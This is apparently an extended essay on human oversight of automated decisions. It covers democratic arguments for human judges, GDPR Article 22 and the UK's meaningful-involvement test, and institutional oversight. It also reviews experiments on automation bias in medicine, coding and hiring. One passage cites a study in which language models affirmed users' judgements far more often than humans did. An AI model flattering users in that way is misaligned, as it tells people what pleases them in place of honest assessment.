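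The third reason, role-reversibility, is Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's own. They argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgement. Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror and a defendant could have been in each other's places, so the verdict is something that citizens impose on themselves. This also gives the juror a reason to take the decision seriously. A machine can't go to prison, so it could never be in the defendant's place. They write that the legal system won't be ready for machine judges until machines can also be defendants.

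It isn't clear how real the possibility of changing places has to be. A wealthy judge will probably never depend on housing benefit. She qualifies if it is enough that the law would apply to her too, but she may have no sense that she could have been the claimant. If she must feel this, many human judges fail the test as well. A legislature could also reply that it already satisfies the principle when it automates a decision, since legislators caught by a speed camera are fined like everyone else. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would have to answer that making a general rule is different from judging a particular person.

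In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) objects that role-reversibility matters only because it serves other ends, which AI judges might achieve in a different way. One such end could be to stop judges from imposing burdens that they would never accept themselves. A human judge may need to be at risk herself to be restrained in this way, but a machine has no comfortable position to protect. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) later defend role-reversibility in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, arguing that it makes mercy possible and that nobody can automate mercy, even in principle. If mercy means that someone who could insist on the full penalty chooses not to, a program that shortens a sentence is only following another rule. This defence suits criminal punishment much better than credit scoring or radiology,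 where people mostly want the right answer.

### When appearance and reality differ

All three reasons require a human who really judges. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser ask a further question, which is whether it matters that a human *seems* to be involved. For them a person is in the loop only if she has meaningful influence over particular cases. This is stricter than Baum and Laux's causal test, by which a clerk who must press "confirm" is in the loop even if she can't press anything else. They combine appearance and reality in four ways:

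| | A person has real influence | No person has real influence |
|---|---|---|
| **A person seems to be involved** | *Manifest humanity*: a doctor makes a diagnosis with the help of a scan | *Skeuomorphic humanity*: a clerk delivers a decision that she has no power to change |
| **No person seems to be involved** | *Faux automation*: hired workers type up receipts that an app claims to scan | *Full automation*: a lottery draws the winners |

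A skeuomorph is a design feature that survives from an older technology after it has lost its function, like the shutter click of a phone camera. In skeuomorphic humanity, the person is the leftover feature. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues' example is an official at a vehicle registration office who turns a driver away because his insurance card is on his phone rather than on paper. Her presence suggests that a good argument might persuade her, but she has no authority to make exceptions. The driver tries to persuade someone who can't help him, and he may never look for someone who can. People may also tell a system more about themselves when they believe a person is behind it.

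Faux automation misdirects complaints. Users of a social network who think an algorithm removed their posts may demand human moderators, even if human moderators made the mistake. It also exposes private information to strangers. Customers of Expensify, an app for expense claims, were dismayed to learn that workers had read their receipts, which can contain sensitive details. Finally, faux automation hides the workers, who by one estimate earned about $2 an hour on the platform Expensify used.

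One product can mislead in both ways. Google's Duplex, which booked appointments by telephone, at first didn't tell the people it called that they were talking to a machine. Google later admitted that humans had started about 25% of the calls and had stepped in on about 15% of those that began automatically.

On this argument, both mismatches also harm the public, because citizens can't sensibly debate whether to automate a decision if they don't know who makes it now. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues do accept some human façades. They think a care robot might rightly keep a human manner permanently if its patients feel better for it. That exception seems safe for comfort, since artificial sympathy does a patient little harm. It doesn't seem safe for decisions, because a claimant loses her chance to appeal if the official she deals with has no real authority.

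### Article 22 and the "solely" automated decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, reflects this view. It applies when a decision about an individual rests solely on automated processing and has legal effects or affects the person significantly (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. According to the law firm Bristows, in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) reads Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people who have never invoked it.

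Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities issued in 2018, an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by having an employee click "approve", although a literal reading of "solely" would allow it. The guidelines require the involvement of someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, and a person who routinely applies the machine's results does not count as human involvement.

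The CJEU considered a less obvious way around the protection in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and passes this score to banks. A bank can say that its own staff made the decision, while SCHUFA can say that it only supplied a number. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) rejected that division and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the passages quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, there would otherwise be a gap in the protection, because a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

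The CJEU therefore considers what determined the result rather than who completed the process. Under this causal test, a loan officer's signature doesn't make a refusal her decision, even if no refusal can take effect without it. As with the medical directors in Arizona, though, her rate of agreement can't show whether she follows the score without thinking or studies each file and finds that the score is usually right. Verfassungsblog notes that the CJEU took the claim about strong reliance from the German court's description.

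The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the role of Uber's human reviewers. According to WageIndicator's April 2023 summary, Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, which cost the drivers a significant part of their income. Uber argued that people had reviewed the software's findings. In rulings of 4 April 2023 on Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, the court rejected this defence and overturned the lower court on the point. It found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers.

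The drivers won access to information. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that three of the four drivers in the deactivation case established that Uber had wrongly refused to explain its automated decisions, while the fourth failed to show this. The court also refused to let Uber withhold the relevant information as a trade secret, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). This outcome fits the second reason for human involvement better than the first, because a driver who knows why the software flagged him can contest the decision even if nobody at Uber listened to him with sympathy.

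### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK has kept the idea behind Article 22 but relaxed the ban. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the article with four new ones, 22A to 22D, and defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The change took effect on 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes it as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An organisation may now let software make most significant decisions if it informs the people affected and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health data.

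The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it does require considering how far the decision relies on profiling. A minister can decide by regulation which kinds of involvement count, subject to Parliament's approval. Parliament set a much lower standard for the intelligence services. The rules on automation don't apply to their decisions if the process gives a person an *opportunity* to accept, reject or influence the result, so a reviewer who never uses that opportunity would be enough.

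For everyone else, the details are in draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) expects the reviewer to:

- assess the decision before it takes effect, while she can still change it;
- be able to influence the outcome, with discretion and authority to alter it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
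- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

She must do this for every person, because a spot check leaves the cases it skips without any human involvement. The system's designers don't count as human involvement either, since they finished their work before anyone applied. This requirement conflicts with the harm account's argument for reviewing only uncertain outputs, because under the ICO's draft any unreviewed output that amounted to a significant decision would count as solely automated.

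The ICO also examined employers' use of recruitment software and found that most of them wrongly thought a person was deciding. In a case study from the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a tool marks applicants red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review every score, but she concentrates on the greens and rejects the reds after a glance. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated, although she clicked the button herself. Two applicants for the same job can therefore receive different kinds of decision, and the one who needed a second look is less likely to get it.

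EPIC, an American privacy group, has criticised the narrow scope of the ICO's guidance as a "massive loophole" for people who act solely on a machine's conclusion. The recruitment findings address part of this criticism, since the ICO treated that behaviour as automation. But the ICO could identify it only by looking at what managers did, which an applicant who receives a rejection with a manager's name on it can't do. The guidance is not yet final. In *AI and recruitment*, Edwin Coe expected the final version later in 2026, with a statutory code of practice to follow.

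### Who decided, and who suffered

The legal test is whether a person truly decided, while the harm account is concerned with whether people came to harm. Suppose a council has 100 flats and 1,000 families who want one. After the council has allocated the flats, an expert panel spends months on the files and establishes which 100 families needed them most. Software working alone housed 92 of those families. A housing officer who read every file, understood the software's ranking and freely changed it would have housed 88.

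On the harm account, the software is the better choice, because four more of the neediest families would have no home if the officer decided. By the ICO's criteria, only the officer's decisions have meaningful human involvement. The council should let the software decide if it cares only about need, but should pay the officer to decide, despite the worse results, if each family has a claim to a human decision.

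Suppose the officer signs the software's list without reading it. The same 92 families get flats, so this is no different from open automation under the harm account. It is worse under the view in this section, because the 900 refused families believe an officer considered them and may not ask for a hearing they think they have already had.

The four families are the hardest part of the case for anyone who defends a right to a human decision, because they are affected people too. An absolute right would hold whether the officer's involvement left four families without a home or forty, which is very hard to accept. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson don't need to defend an absolute right, since they want to protect only certain spheres of human judgement, and their main example is the criminal trial. Deciding who gets a flat may fall outside those spheres.

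A council could also let the software make the list, say so openly, and offer every refused family a hearing with an officer who can change the result. The UK's safeguards provide roughly this, although the council would have to meet the stricter conditions for sensitive data if it used data about a family's health. A hearing might also reduce errors by bringing out facts that the file lacks. But families have to ask for one, and those who speak little English or have already given up on the council are the least likely to ask. Some of them will be among the eight whom the software missed.

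### If people would rather have the machine

A natural objection is that the families themselves might choose the software. Before the flats are allocated, each of the neediest families has a 92% chance of getting one with the software and 88% with the officer. If the human is there for their sake, it seems odd to insist on an officer who lowers their chances.

Some evidence suggests that people value human judges. Lat's *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)* mentions research on a "human-AI fairness gap", in which people see human judges as fairer than AI judges. But this doesn't answer the objection, because someone can find a human judge fairer and still choose the machine after learning that it makes fewer mistakes. In a useful experiment, people would learn both error rates and then choose between the two, ideally for a decision that affects them. Attitudes may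 also differ between a trial and a job application. The ICO's research on recruitment found a tension between wanting the efficiency of automation and wanting to keep human oversight.

Evidence that people prefer machines would matter most to the arguments from dignity and from reasons, because people can usually give up claims that belong to them. The GDPR already lets people consent to automated decisions. If the council offers both, a family that prefers the software could accept it without taking the officer away from a family that wants him. But the choice has to be real. A job applicant who must accept automated screening or withdraw hasn't shown a preference for it, and someone who chose human review without knowing that the reviewer approves whatever the software proposes hasn't made a real choice either.

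Role-reversibility concerns how citizens govern one another, not only what one defendant wants. American defendants can often give up their right to a jury, but they get a human judge instead. If Brennan-Marquez and Henderson are right, a defendant who would rather be judged by an accurate machine can't make that choice alone.

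## The view that oversight belongs to institutions, not to one person

A hearing with a housing officer helps a refused family only if the officer notices what the software got wrong. Some writers doubt that overseers can do this reliably, however expert, free or well-meaning they are. A fifth view is that organisations should bear most of the responsibility for oversight: the agency that buys the system, the hospital that staffs the ward, and the regulators who supervise them.

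### What Green found in 41 policies

Green (2021) makes the best-known case for this view in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He collected 41 policy documents from around the world. Of these, 23 were laws or bills and eight were official guidance. The other ten concerned controversial American risk scores used in criminal justice or by Allegheny County to decide which reports of child neglect to investigate.

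Green uses "human oversight" to mean human judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result, as when a judge decides whether to follow a recommendation to release a defendant. His criticism is therefore aimed at the person who handles each case. It applies much less to a senior radiologist who audits a tool's results every week.

| What the policy does | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
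|---|---|---|---|
| Restricts "solely" automated decisions | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR | Most high-stakes public decisions already involve a person, and a token one satisfies the letter of the law |
| Stresses human discretion | 14 | Canada's directive, under which a human makes the final decision in high-impact federal cases | People tend to override the algorithm in the wrong cases |
| Requires "meaningful" involvement | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | The policies don't define it, and its usual ingredients don't reliably help |

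The usual components of human oversight are the authority to disagree, an understanding of the system, and attention to all the relevant information. Green argues from experiments, examined in the next section, that authority and understanding often fail to improve decisions and that full attention is very hard to achieve.

Green's claim that people are "unable" to oversee algorithms goes further than his evidence. He cites an evaluation in Allegheny County in which staff overrode many of the tool's errors, and he says it is an open question how far oversight could improve. But his argument doesn't need the stronger claim. If a law relies on people to catch errors, there should be evidence that they catch them in that setting, and Green found that the policies rarely cited any.

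### How a weak safeguard can protect a bad tool

Green also claims that a requirement for human oversight can do harm even when it changes no decisions, because it makes a faulty tool look safe to adopt.

Green's main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years, at sentencing. The court was worried about errors and bias, so it required a list of known concerns to accompany the score and told judges to use their discretion. It then upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular because the score can only improve sentences by changing some of them, and courts have no reason to use it if it can't change any.

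The court's approach can be partly defended, because a score that made no difference to Loomis could make a difference to someone else, and a judge can give a factor some weight without letting it decide the outcome. But this doesn't answer Green's more basic complaint that, if the court doubted the score was accurate and fair, its list of warnings did nothing to improve the score, and each judge had to guess how much to discount it.

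Oversight can also make front-line staff a "moral crumple zone", meaning that they take the blame when the system fails, while the agency takes the credit when things go well. Austria's public employment service praised the algorithm it used to sort job seekers as objective and precise, but when critics pointed out its limitations, the service described it as only a "second opinion" that staff would review. Green makes a similar point about a wrongful arrest in Detroit, where the police chief blamed his investigators and not the facial recognition system he had chosen to use.

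Green adds that even perfect oversight would leave some objections unanswered. Someone who opposes police facial recognition because it expands surveillance would still object if an officer corrected every false match. Good oversight could make the system harder to oppose, because its supporters could point to its accuracy.

It is harder to tell how much the promise of oversight affects what governments buy. Green's evidence is largely what courts, agencies and vendors wrote in defence of their tools. It shows that they used the promise of oversight to justify the tools, but not that they would have given up the tools without it.

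### Evidence before adoption

Green instead proposes "institutional oversight", a two-stage process that an agency would have to go through before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions.

In the first stage, the agency writes a public report to justify the algorithm. It has to show that society shouldn't ban the use outright, as Green thinks it should ban police facial recognition. It then considers how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given what is at stake. For Green, an algorithm is trustworthy if rigorous tests show that it is accurate and fair, and if outsiders can inspect its code, training data and development.

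| | The decision needs little discretion | The decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only humans decide; the algorithm helps only where research shows a benefit | Only humans decide |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only humans decide; the algorithm helps only where research shows a benefit |

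If humans will work with the algorithm, the agency must also test how well they perform together. Green suggests starting with laypeople in a laboratory, because such studies are quick and cheap, and then testing the professionals who would use the system. After adopting the system, the agency keeps monitoring its use, for example by checking whether staff override the algorithm more often for one racial group than for another.

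In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report and can reject the proposal. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. The council discusses each department's report at a public meeting.

The tests have to show both whether the software improves staff decisions and whether staff improve on the software's results. Suppose that of every 100 fraud accusations a benefits agency makes, caseworkers alone get 10 wrong, software alone gets 5 wrong, and caseworkers who use the software get 7 wrong. The agency could truthfully report that the software helps its staff, but it couldn't claim that its staff protect the public from the software's mistakes, because their involvement raises the number of wrong accusations from 5 to 7. Green wants evidence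 on both points before adoption. That seems right for any agency that presents its staff as a safeguard, although rejecting the software altogether would leave three more people in every 100 wrongly accused than if caseworkers used it.

Green's proposal could also recreate the problem he describes. A council that approves a long technical report without understanding it is rubber-stamping too, and its vote gives the tool more legitimacy than a caseworker's signature would. The main protection against this is the requirement for tests, so the proposal's success depends on who runs them and whether anyone else can check the results.

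### Why the strengths of humans and machines don't simply add up

Engineers used to divide work between people and machines by listing what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at", or MABA-MABA for short. Crootof and colleagues say policymakers fall into the "MABA-MABA trap" when they respond to an algorithm's weaknesses by adding a human who is supposed to supply the missing strengths. This mistake makes human oversight look better than it is.

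In the CT example, suppose that the tool and a radiologist working alone each find 90 of every 100 bleeds. The hospital might expect her to find nine of the ten bleeds that the tool misses, so that only one gets through. But this assumes that those ten are no harder for her than the rest, and that she reads the scans as carefully as she would without the tool. The tool is likely to miss faint bleeds that radiologists also find difficult, and the word "normal" on the screen gives her a reason to move on. If she finds only three of the ten, seven get through instead of one.

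Crootof and colleagues conclude that regulation should cover the whole human-machine system. For the hospital, this would mean looking at the tool's accuracy and the radiologist's qualifications, but also at how the tool presents its results, how many scans a radiologist reads per shift, and whether managers reward speed. They draw lessons from railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices, where regulators already treat people and machines as parts of one system. They agree on this even though they disagree about how good algorithms are.

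The AI Act only partly follows this advice. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act divides responsibility for the bias unevenly between providers and deployers, and that its focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes. A provider can warn radiologists not to trust its tool's output too much, but the hospital deploying the tool decides how many scans they are asked to read.

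### Institutionalised distrust

Institutions can be designed on the assumption that human overseers will sometimes fail. Johann Laux, who later devised the causal test with Baum, proposed this in 2024 under the name "institutionalised distrust". He took the idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that people can trust a democracy partly because its rules assume that officials may abuse their power. Elections, courts and limited terms of office protect citizens who trusted the wrong person.

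Laux thinks overseers fail mainly because they lack competence or have the wrong incentives. Either problem can affect the person who takes part in a decision and the person who reviews it afterwards. He draws six principles from democratic theory to address these problems.

| Principle | What it could mean for the CT tool | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | The hospital shows by testing that its overseers can do the job | Somebody has to define success, which is easier for deaths than for fairness |
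| Periodic mandates | The hospital changes its outside auditor every few years | A new auditor has less experience |
| Collective decisions | Several people decide whether to suspend the tool | Groups can amplify their members' mistakes |
| Limited powers | No single body controls all the reviews | Power may pass to a less competent body |
| Accountability | Patients can complain, appeal or sue if oversight fails | They need to know how the oversight worked |
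| Transparency | The hospital publishes its procedures and test results | Laypeople have to be able to understand them |

Laux finds that the principles address bad incentives more reliably than they address incompetence. For example, rotating auditors makes it harder for the toolmaker to win them over, but the hospital may lose an auditor who knows the tool's weaknesses.

Article 14(5) of the AI Act requires two people to confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it. Laux notes that the draft he studied gave no reason for choosing two, and he argues that a group needs at least three members before pooling its judgements makes it more accurate. That is true of a majority vote, but Article 14(5) requires both people to agree. If each person wrongly confirms 30% of false matches and correctly confirms 90% of true ones, and they judge independently, both will confirm only 9% of the false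 matches but also only 81% of the true ones. Requiring two people to agree can therefore protect the public from wrongful arrests, but it also misses more genuine suspects. Much of this protection disappears if the second person knows that the first has already agreed.

### Real-time, systemic and compliance oversight

Gaube and colleagues divide the work among at least three layers. For the CT tool, the layers could look like this:

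| Layer | Who acts | What they look at | What they can do | A failure they could catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Radiologist | One patient's scan and the tool's output | Correct the report before anyone acts on it | The tool mistakes the effects of recent surgery for a new bleed |
| Systemic | Developers, clinical safety officer | Results from many patients over days or weeks | Retrain or redesign the tool, or change how staff use it | The tool misses more bleeds in women than in men |
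| Compliance | Compliance officer | Patient reports, contracts and legal duties | Enforce those duties, for instance by ordering retraining | The hospital uses the tool on children, although its contract covers only adults |

The systemic layer is needed partly because one operator sees too few cases to notice a small rise in errors. Suppose a software update raises the tool's error rate from 2% to 3%. A radiologist who reads 100 scans a week would expect three errors instead of two, which she couldn't distinguish from an ordinary bad week. Across 1,000 scans, the department would expect 30 instead of 20. Chance alone would rarely produce a jump that large, so the safety officer has good reason to investigate.

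But the safety officer can count only the errors she hears about. If the radiologist corrects the tool's reports without telling her, the final diagnoses will be right and the tool may appear to be working well. Good real-time oversight can therefore hide a fault from the systemic layer unless the hospital records what the tool originally proposed. If the radiologist does report a series of errors, the clinical lead can suspend the tool for the affected conditions and inform the vendor.

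The compliance layer is the least clear of the three. Gaube and colleagues define it as monitoring the task in real time, but their example is a compliance officer who uses patient reports to order retraining, which would normally happen after the event. The layer still has a distinct purpose, because a hospital could use a tool on patients for whom it had no permission, even if the tool worked well on average and each radiologist used it carefully.

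### The people around the system

An organisation can have all three layers on its chart without the people in them talking to each other. In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that the quality of oversight depends more on relationships between people than on the relationship between one person and a machine. She builds on research by Pakarinen and Huising, who found that expertise in fields such as radiology, policing and law arises through networks of social interaction. On this account, an expert who moves to a new workplace doesn't automatically bring her ability to oversee a system with her.

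Banks describes the relationships that professionals who use an AI system have with one another, with its developers, and with the people affected by their decisions. AI could weaken the relationships among professionals. A radiologist unsure about a scan might once have asked a colleague, but a precise score on her screen may make this seem unnecessary. Banks also cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than humans did, and users preferred the models that did so. She worries that professionals who get used to such affirmation will become less willing to hear criticism from colleagues.

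That study is weak evidence about hospitals, because a CT tool's probability score contains no flattery and people who chat with a language model may differ from radiologists at work. But a hospital could test the first part of the worry by comparing how often radiologists ask for a second opinion before and after it introduces the tool.

The relationship between professionals and developers matters because each group knows things the other doesn't. Professionals can help to collect and repair data, monitor the model alongside engineers, and explain how they actually work. This collaboration is a practical solution when few people are experts in the task, the system and its failures all at once. The strongest form of the theory behind it, that expertise exists only in relationships, is harder to accept, because a radiologist working alone can still recognise a bleed, even though she learned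 to do so from other people.

### Doubts among financial regulators

Some financial regulators have begun to express similar doubts. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the global financial system, suggested in May 2026 that keeping overall accountability matters more than keeping a human in the loop.

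Banks and insurers had already told the Bank of England something like this at meetings in late 2025. The Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that participants said the rise of AI agents, which carry out many steps without a person directing each one, challenged the idea of a human in the loop. Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what whole systems can do. The firms had an interest in saying so, since checking every action costs them money, but the Bank's own officials have since taken a similar position.

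In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) described how AI agents are changing cyber risk, markets and payments. She said that relying on a human in the loop for every action by an agent was "unlikely to be realistic", according to CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*. The Bank was considering circuit breakers or kill switches that could limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty models caused a crash.

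One of her reasons supports the institutional view particularly well. If many agents respond to the same trigger in the same way, they could make a market panic worse. An overseer at one bank might see an AI agent sell some bonds, check its reasons and correctly find them sensible. But if overseers at fifty other banks approve the same sale within the same minute, the price could collapse. No overseer at a single bank could spot or stop this, because that requires a view of the whole market and power over it.

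The FSB hasn't rejected individual approval altogether. According to the law firm Freshfields, the FSB's sound practices identify six forms of human oversight, which include having a person approve every decision and having people handle only exceptions. Firms are supposed to choose a form based on how important, risky, autonomous, complex and explainable each use of AI is. This fits Green's view that the right role for a person depends on the decision, though Green would also want evidence that the chosen form works.

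### When institutions act late or share the blame

Institutions can be too slow to help the person whose case has gone wrong. If the department takes two weeks to discover that the software update has raised the tool's error rate from 2% to 3%, the tool will have made about 20 additional errors in 2,000 scans. A radiologist who corrects 70% of them helps about 14 patients for whom even a good audit would come too late.

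Some institutional decisions, such as testing a tool before adoption or restricting it to adults, come early enough to prevent harm, but only from failures that somebody anticipated. The case for having a person check individual outputs is therefore strongest where errors are hard to predict and impossible to undo. A hospital can't undo brain damage from a missed bleed, whereas an agency can repay a wrongly withheld benefit, although the family may suffer in the meantime. Delaying adoption can also harm patients, such as when a hospital spends a year reviewing a tool that would have found bleeds its radiologists miss.

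The other worry is that people who share responsibility for oversight may each leave it to someone else. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found this risk with just two designated overseers, since each could assume that the other had checked. More layers create more opportunities for the same mistake. The radiologist may assume that the safety officer is tracking errors, while the safety officer assumes that the radiologist is reporting them.

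Green would require the leaders who adopt an algorithm to justify their decision in public, so that they can't easily blame front-line staff later. This identifies who is answerable for choosing the tool, but not who should notice if it gets worse six months after it is adopted. An institution also has to name one person for each task, including passing information from one layer to another. If two people have to check the same output, each should record a judgement before seeing the other's.

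### What remains for the individual overseer

None of these writers wants to remove people from oversight. Green expects humans to make most decisions that need a lot of discretion, and he accepts that a trustworthy algorithm for routine decisions may still need someone to supervise it. He objects to treating that person's presence as proof that the algorithm is safe.

This makes the radiologist's job narrower and easier to define. She deals with patients whose circumstances the tool doesn't take into account, corrects errors that can't wait for the next audit, and reports what she finds. She can't be expected to detect a one-point rise in the error rate or make up for a tool the hospital shouldn't have bought.

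She remains responsible for her own negligence. But if investigators find that she missed a faint bleed late on a night shift, they should also ask what evidence the hospital had that someone in her position would catch it.

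## Whether people catch the mistakes of AI systems

Two of the five accounts fail if people don't notice when an AI system is wrong. On the safeguard account, an overseer who never detects an error can't reduce harm by correcting outputs. On the expert account, a radiologist's training doesn't help the patient if the tool's answer keeps her from using that training. If the overseer is seen as a free and responsible agent, she can answer only for errors she had a fair chance of noticing. The institutional view is less exposed because an audit can find errors that individuals miss, although whoever plans the audit needs to know how many they miss. The view that the human is there for the people affected hardly depends on whether overseers catch errors. A family refused housing would still have a claim to a hearing even if the housing officer were no better than the software at spotting errors.

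### Two kinds of error

Automation bias leads to errors of *commission*, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of *omission*, in which she misses what the system didn't flag. A radiologist makes an error of commission if she reports a haemorrhage because the CT tool marked a calcium deposit as blood. She makes an error of omission if she moves on to the next patient because the tool scored a real bleed as normal. Alberdi (2009) gives the example of an experienced radar operator who misses a target he would have seen on a plain screen, because the computer didn't highlight it.

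In a 1998 flight simulator study by Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues, every pilot who received a false engine warning made an error of commission by shutting the engine down. The same pilots insisted in interviews that they would never shut down an engine in response to such a warning and would only reduce it to idle. People can evidently be wrong about how they react to automated advice, which is a problem for any rule that relies on their self-knowledge.

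People can miss an AI system's mistake for reasons other than automation bias. A radiologist, for example, might have missed a faint bleed even without the AI tool. To show that the tool caused the miss, researchers need to know how similar people do on the same cases without it, and some of the most quoted figures lack this comparison.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomised trial in Pakistan of how doctors use ChatGPT in diagnosis. The 44 doctors who took part had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) or ignore it. For one group, the researchers had inserted serious clinical errors into the advice on three of the cases, while the other group could get only correct advice.

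A trial gave two groups of doctors access to ChatGPT, one with flawed advice and the other with correct advice. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted it, and those exposed to the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Patel, who writes a healthcare newsletter, gives the scores as 73.3% and 84.9%. Because both groups had ChatGPT, the trial doesn't show how the doctors would have done without it, although Patel presents the gap as the effect of using AI.

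The average gap of 11.6 percentage points also understates the gap on the three cases with flawed advice. If the correct advice on the other three cases helped both groups equally, the whole difference came from the flawed cases, and the gap there would be about 23 points. The doctors still scored far above zero, so they must have resisted some of the bad advice or reasoned well in spite of it.

Half of the cases contained an error, so the doctors had more reason to be suspicious than they would in daily use. The trial was also small, and the doctors diagnosed written cases rather than patients.

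Bauer also cites a 2023 experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans with and without AI. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI. Bauer reads this as the kind of failure that the AI Act's awareness duty is aimed at but can't prevent. But the figure is a share of the errors that remained with AI, so it could be high even if the tool helped a great deal. If clinicians made 20 errors in 100 scans without AI and 11 with it, and five of the 11 came from following the tool, automation bias would explain 45.5% of the errors made with AI even though the total had almost halved.

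Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* reports that, in a study of chest X-rays, doctors who saw incorrect AI advice got only about a quarter of the diagnoses right. The advice probably didn't cause all of their errors, because an X-ray that an AI system misreads may be difficult for people too.

### Checking without detecting

People can miss errors even when they check. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent sometimes produced correct code, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes produced code that looked fine but was wrong. The researchers recorded what the participants did, where they looked, how their bodies responded and how confident they felt.

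Many participants were highly confident even though they had missed a silent defect. Some ran only generic checks, others never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and others had that evidence but misread it. In an earlier study with 12 people, users accepted plausible output without checking it thoroughly and realised this only in retrospect.

Telling an operator to be more careful may help if she didn't check the AI's output, but it won't help much if she checked the wrong thing. A radiologist could carefully check every image of a head CT and still miss a small bleed near the base of the skull because nobody has told her that the tool tends to fail there. How confident she feels isn't a reliable sign of whether she is missing errors, so a hospital learns little by asking its overseers whether they feel in control.

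### Biased advice in hiring and lending

The largest of the recent experiments, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether people correct discrimination by an AI system. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose whom to hire or lend to from a pool of applicants. The professionals received recommendations from an AI system that the researchers had programmed to be either fair or discriminatory.

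Professionals overseeing an AI system followed its advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the system was biased, according to a conference abstract by Gaudeul and colleagues. If they could recognise the discriminatory system, they should have followed it less often than the fair one. In signal detection terms, they showed no sensitivity to the difference, perhaps because the bias was visible only across many applicants.

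It is harder to say how much the advice influenced them. EU Policy Lab (2024), an account by the Commission's policy researchers, says that overseers "largely ignored" the advice, which seems inconsistent with an agreement rate of 55%. Both can be true if much of the agreement was coincidental. Someone choosing between two equally good applicants without looking at the advice would still match it about half the time. Campagner (2026) argues for measuring AI's influence by whether decisions improve, as well as by whether people agree with it.

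The fair system reduced gender bias in the final choices but didn't eliminate it (EU Policy Lab, 2025). In this experiment, repairing the system helped women more than having a professional oversee a biased one. This supports the institutional view, because recruiters can't repair the system themselves.

Participants' choices also reflected the bias of AI recommendations in a University of Washington experiment, described in HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. They chose three of five candidates to interview, first without AI and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations. Four of the candidates had equal credentials, and their names and affiliations signalled their race. The researchers simulated the AI to control how biased it was, so the experiment doesn't show how often real systems are as biased as the severe version.

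### When the system is better than the person

The opposite mistake is to override a system that is right. *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an In-Mind article for general readers, calls this *verschlimmbessern*, German for making something worse by trying to improve it. The article draws on a 2025 paper by Rieger, Onnasch and colleagues about why highly reliable systems often lead to disappointing results. In many experiments, people with AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. Researchers have found this in medical diagnosis, baggage screening, face matching, sports betting and the detection of fake reviews.

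In-Mind suggests several causes. People responsible for a decision want to contribute to it, and approving every output feels wrong even when it would give the best results. They tend to underestimate a system's accuracy even after seeing the statistics. They may also reject advice from a machine that they would accept from a person.

The same person can trust an AI system both too much and too little, following it in some cases where it is wrong and overruling it in others where it is right. The main thing people lack in the experiments is a way to tell these cases apart, and a general instruction to trust the system less doesn't give them one.

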